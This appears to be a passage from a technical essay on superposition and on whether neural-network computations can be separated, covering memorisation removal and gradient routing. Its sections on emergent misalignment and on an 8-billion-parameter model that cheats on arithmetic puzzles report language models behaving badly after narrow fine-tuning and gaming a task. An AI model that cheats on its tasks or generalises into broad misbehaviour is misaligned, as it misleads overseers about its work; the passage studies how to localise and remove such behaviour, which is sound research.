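Real networks store several features in the same neurons, where a feature is a property of the input such as "mentions a dog". A layer with 100 neurons has only 100 mutually perpendicular directions, so if it represents more than 100 features, some of their directions must overlap. The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) defines features as being in superposition if their directions overlap but a single decoder can still recover each of them to a stated accuracy. The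 overlap causes interference, in which reading one feature also picks up part of another.

Sharing can still be worthwhile when features are rare. Suppose two independent features each equal 1 on one per cent of examples and 0 on the rest, and a single number stores the first minus the second. One ReLU unit recovers the first feature from positive values, and another recovers the second from negative values. The method fails only when both features are present, which happens on one example in 10,000. If the loss is half the squared error, the average loss is 0.0001, compared with 0.005 if one feature were dropped.

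However, two features can share a neuron without sharing a weight. Suppose the network stores $f_1 + u f_2$, where only $f_1$ is useful. The weight $u$ belongs to $f_2$ alone, so training can shrink it without changing anything useful. If $u$ starts at $-0.9$, $f_2$ affects the ReLU unit's output only when both features are present, so the curvature for $u$ is only 0.0001. At a learning rate of 0.1, halving $u$ takes about 69,000 steps. Here superposition gives the useless feature a weak gradient but doesn't bind it to the useful one.

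Components are bound more tightly to useful computation when a network computes new features with shared neurons. Shi and colleagues describe an experiment by Elhage and others in which a small network learned the absolute values of more inputs than it had hidden neurons. Several neurons worked together to produce each output. Some features excited unrelated outputs, and another neuron suppressed the error. Removing one part of such an arrangement can expose an error elsewhere, as deleting the compensated component did above. The experiment shows this only for a small network. Shi and colleagues also point out that a feature can be readable from a trained network without the network using it.

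### Behaviours that change together

In emergent misalignment, fine-tuning a language model on a narrow task with some undesirable element makes it behave badly on many unrelated prompts. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) describes the effect as robust across model families, sizes and fine-tuning methods, including rank-1 adapters. Such an adapter can change a layer's output only along one direction, so a very small update can change many behaviours.

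The fine-tuning data don't require the broader change in behavior, so in that sense it hitchhikes on a change that lowers the training loss. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) tried to separate the two changes by varying the learning schedule in one narrow fine-tuning task. They found no strong runs that matched or improved on the original training loss while behaving better on the broader questions. The fine-tuning also shifted the model's internal activations in overlapping directions on the training and evaluation prompts.

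This fits the idea that the behaviours share machinery, but a search over learning schedules covers only a few of the possible solutions. The broad behaviour may also have no effect on the narrow training loss, in which case training on that loss creates no pressure to separate the two behaviours. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* adds that the measured size of the effect depends on the judge and the threshold, and that some measurements do not distinguish misalignment from a general loss of ability. Researchers still disagree about why narrow training has such broad effects.

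### Memorised text and separate weights

Memorised text offers a more direct test of whether two computations can be separated. Ghosal and colleagues trained a model on 20,000 children's stories and 100 more, repeated 128 times each. They tried to remove the memorised stories by deleting the neurons most responsible for them. This damaged the model's general ability more than removing memorised strings of random tokens did. With the gentler of their two methods of finding the neurons, only the random strings were easy to remove. Memorising the stories lowered the training loss, so it was not free-riding, but the experiment shows that two computations can be hard to separate after ordinary training.

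Ghosal and colleagues also prove that, under certain assumptions, gradient descent with infinitely small steps doesn't reach the separated solution even though it exists. This is because gradient descent tends towards small weight changes. Suppose an example has a general feature of size 1 and a peculiar feature of size 0.5, and the network has to raise its output on that example by 1. The smallest change adds 0.8 to the weight on the general feature and 0.4 to the weight on the peculiar one. Using only the peculiar feature would require adding 2 to its weight. Training on this example therefore puts most of the memorisation into the general weight. Other examples that use the general feature may later push that weight back.

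In gradient routing, the designers decide which weights each training example may update. The technique can test whether capabilities are separable even when ordinary training doesn't separate them. In *Gradient Routing*, Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024) sent updates from selected words in stories about forests and trees mainly to extra neurons, then deleted those neurons and briefly retrained the model on other stories. The loss on forest stories was 1.91, compared with 1.47 for an ordinary model, while the loss on other stories rose only from 1.59 to 1.67. In a larger, 700-million-parameter model, they routed updates from 20 terms related to virology. Deleting the chosen region at first raised the loss by 1.94 on ordinary text and 1.69 on biology text. After a short repair on ordinary text and some retraining on biology, the increases were 0.03 and 0.18. Most of the damage to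 ordinary text therefore came from a dependence on the deleted region that a few steps of training could undo.

In *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL*, Ward, Hu and colleagues (2026) isolate the effect of restricting updates. They added two sets of neurons to a model with 8 billion parameters and trained it on arithmetic puzzles that it could solve or cheat on. When both sets learned from every response, the model still cheated on about 22 per cent of its attempts after one set was deleted. When responses that a monitor had flagged as cheating updated only the set due for deletion, cheating fell almost to zero after the deletion, and the model solved puzzles about as well. Solving and cheating were separable, but ordinary updates had spread the cheating across both sets.

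Once computations are separate, ordinary gradients can help keep them apart. *Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025) trained a model on English and Spanish stories and reserved a small part of it for Spanish. When gradients were later measured without any restriction, those from Spanish text were concentrated mostly in the Spanish part. Old copies of a computation may also fade after it is moved. *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (2026) moves hazardous knowledge into a removable part of a model and trains the original part to handle general text alone. According to the paper, the hazardous knowledge left in the original part then "loses its support and decays".

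The usual response to concerns about entanglement is that large networks have so many parameters that some direction will nearly always separate a free-riding subnetwork from useful computation. The routing experiments give this some support. Shilov and colleagues measured how much Spanish leaked into the rest of the network from unlabelled text, and found that leakage fell as the models grew from 8 million to 64 million parameters. In the largest model, the rest of the network learned only as much from 144 million unlabelled Spanish tokens as it would have from 965,000 tokens in ordinary training. Ghosal and colleagues likewise found that larger models lost less general ability when their method removed memorised text. But these models are small by current standards, and in both cases the researchers imposed a separation that the loss alone would not have required.

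Ordinary training may not give every feature its own neuron, even in a network with enough neurons to do so. Shi and colleagues report that Lecomte and others found that random starting weights can place several features on the same neuron, and that noise or a penalty favouring sparse activity can keep them there.
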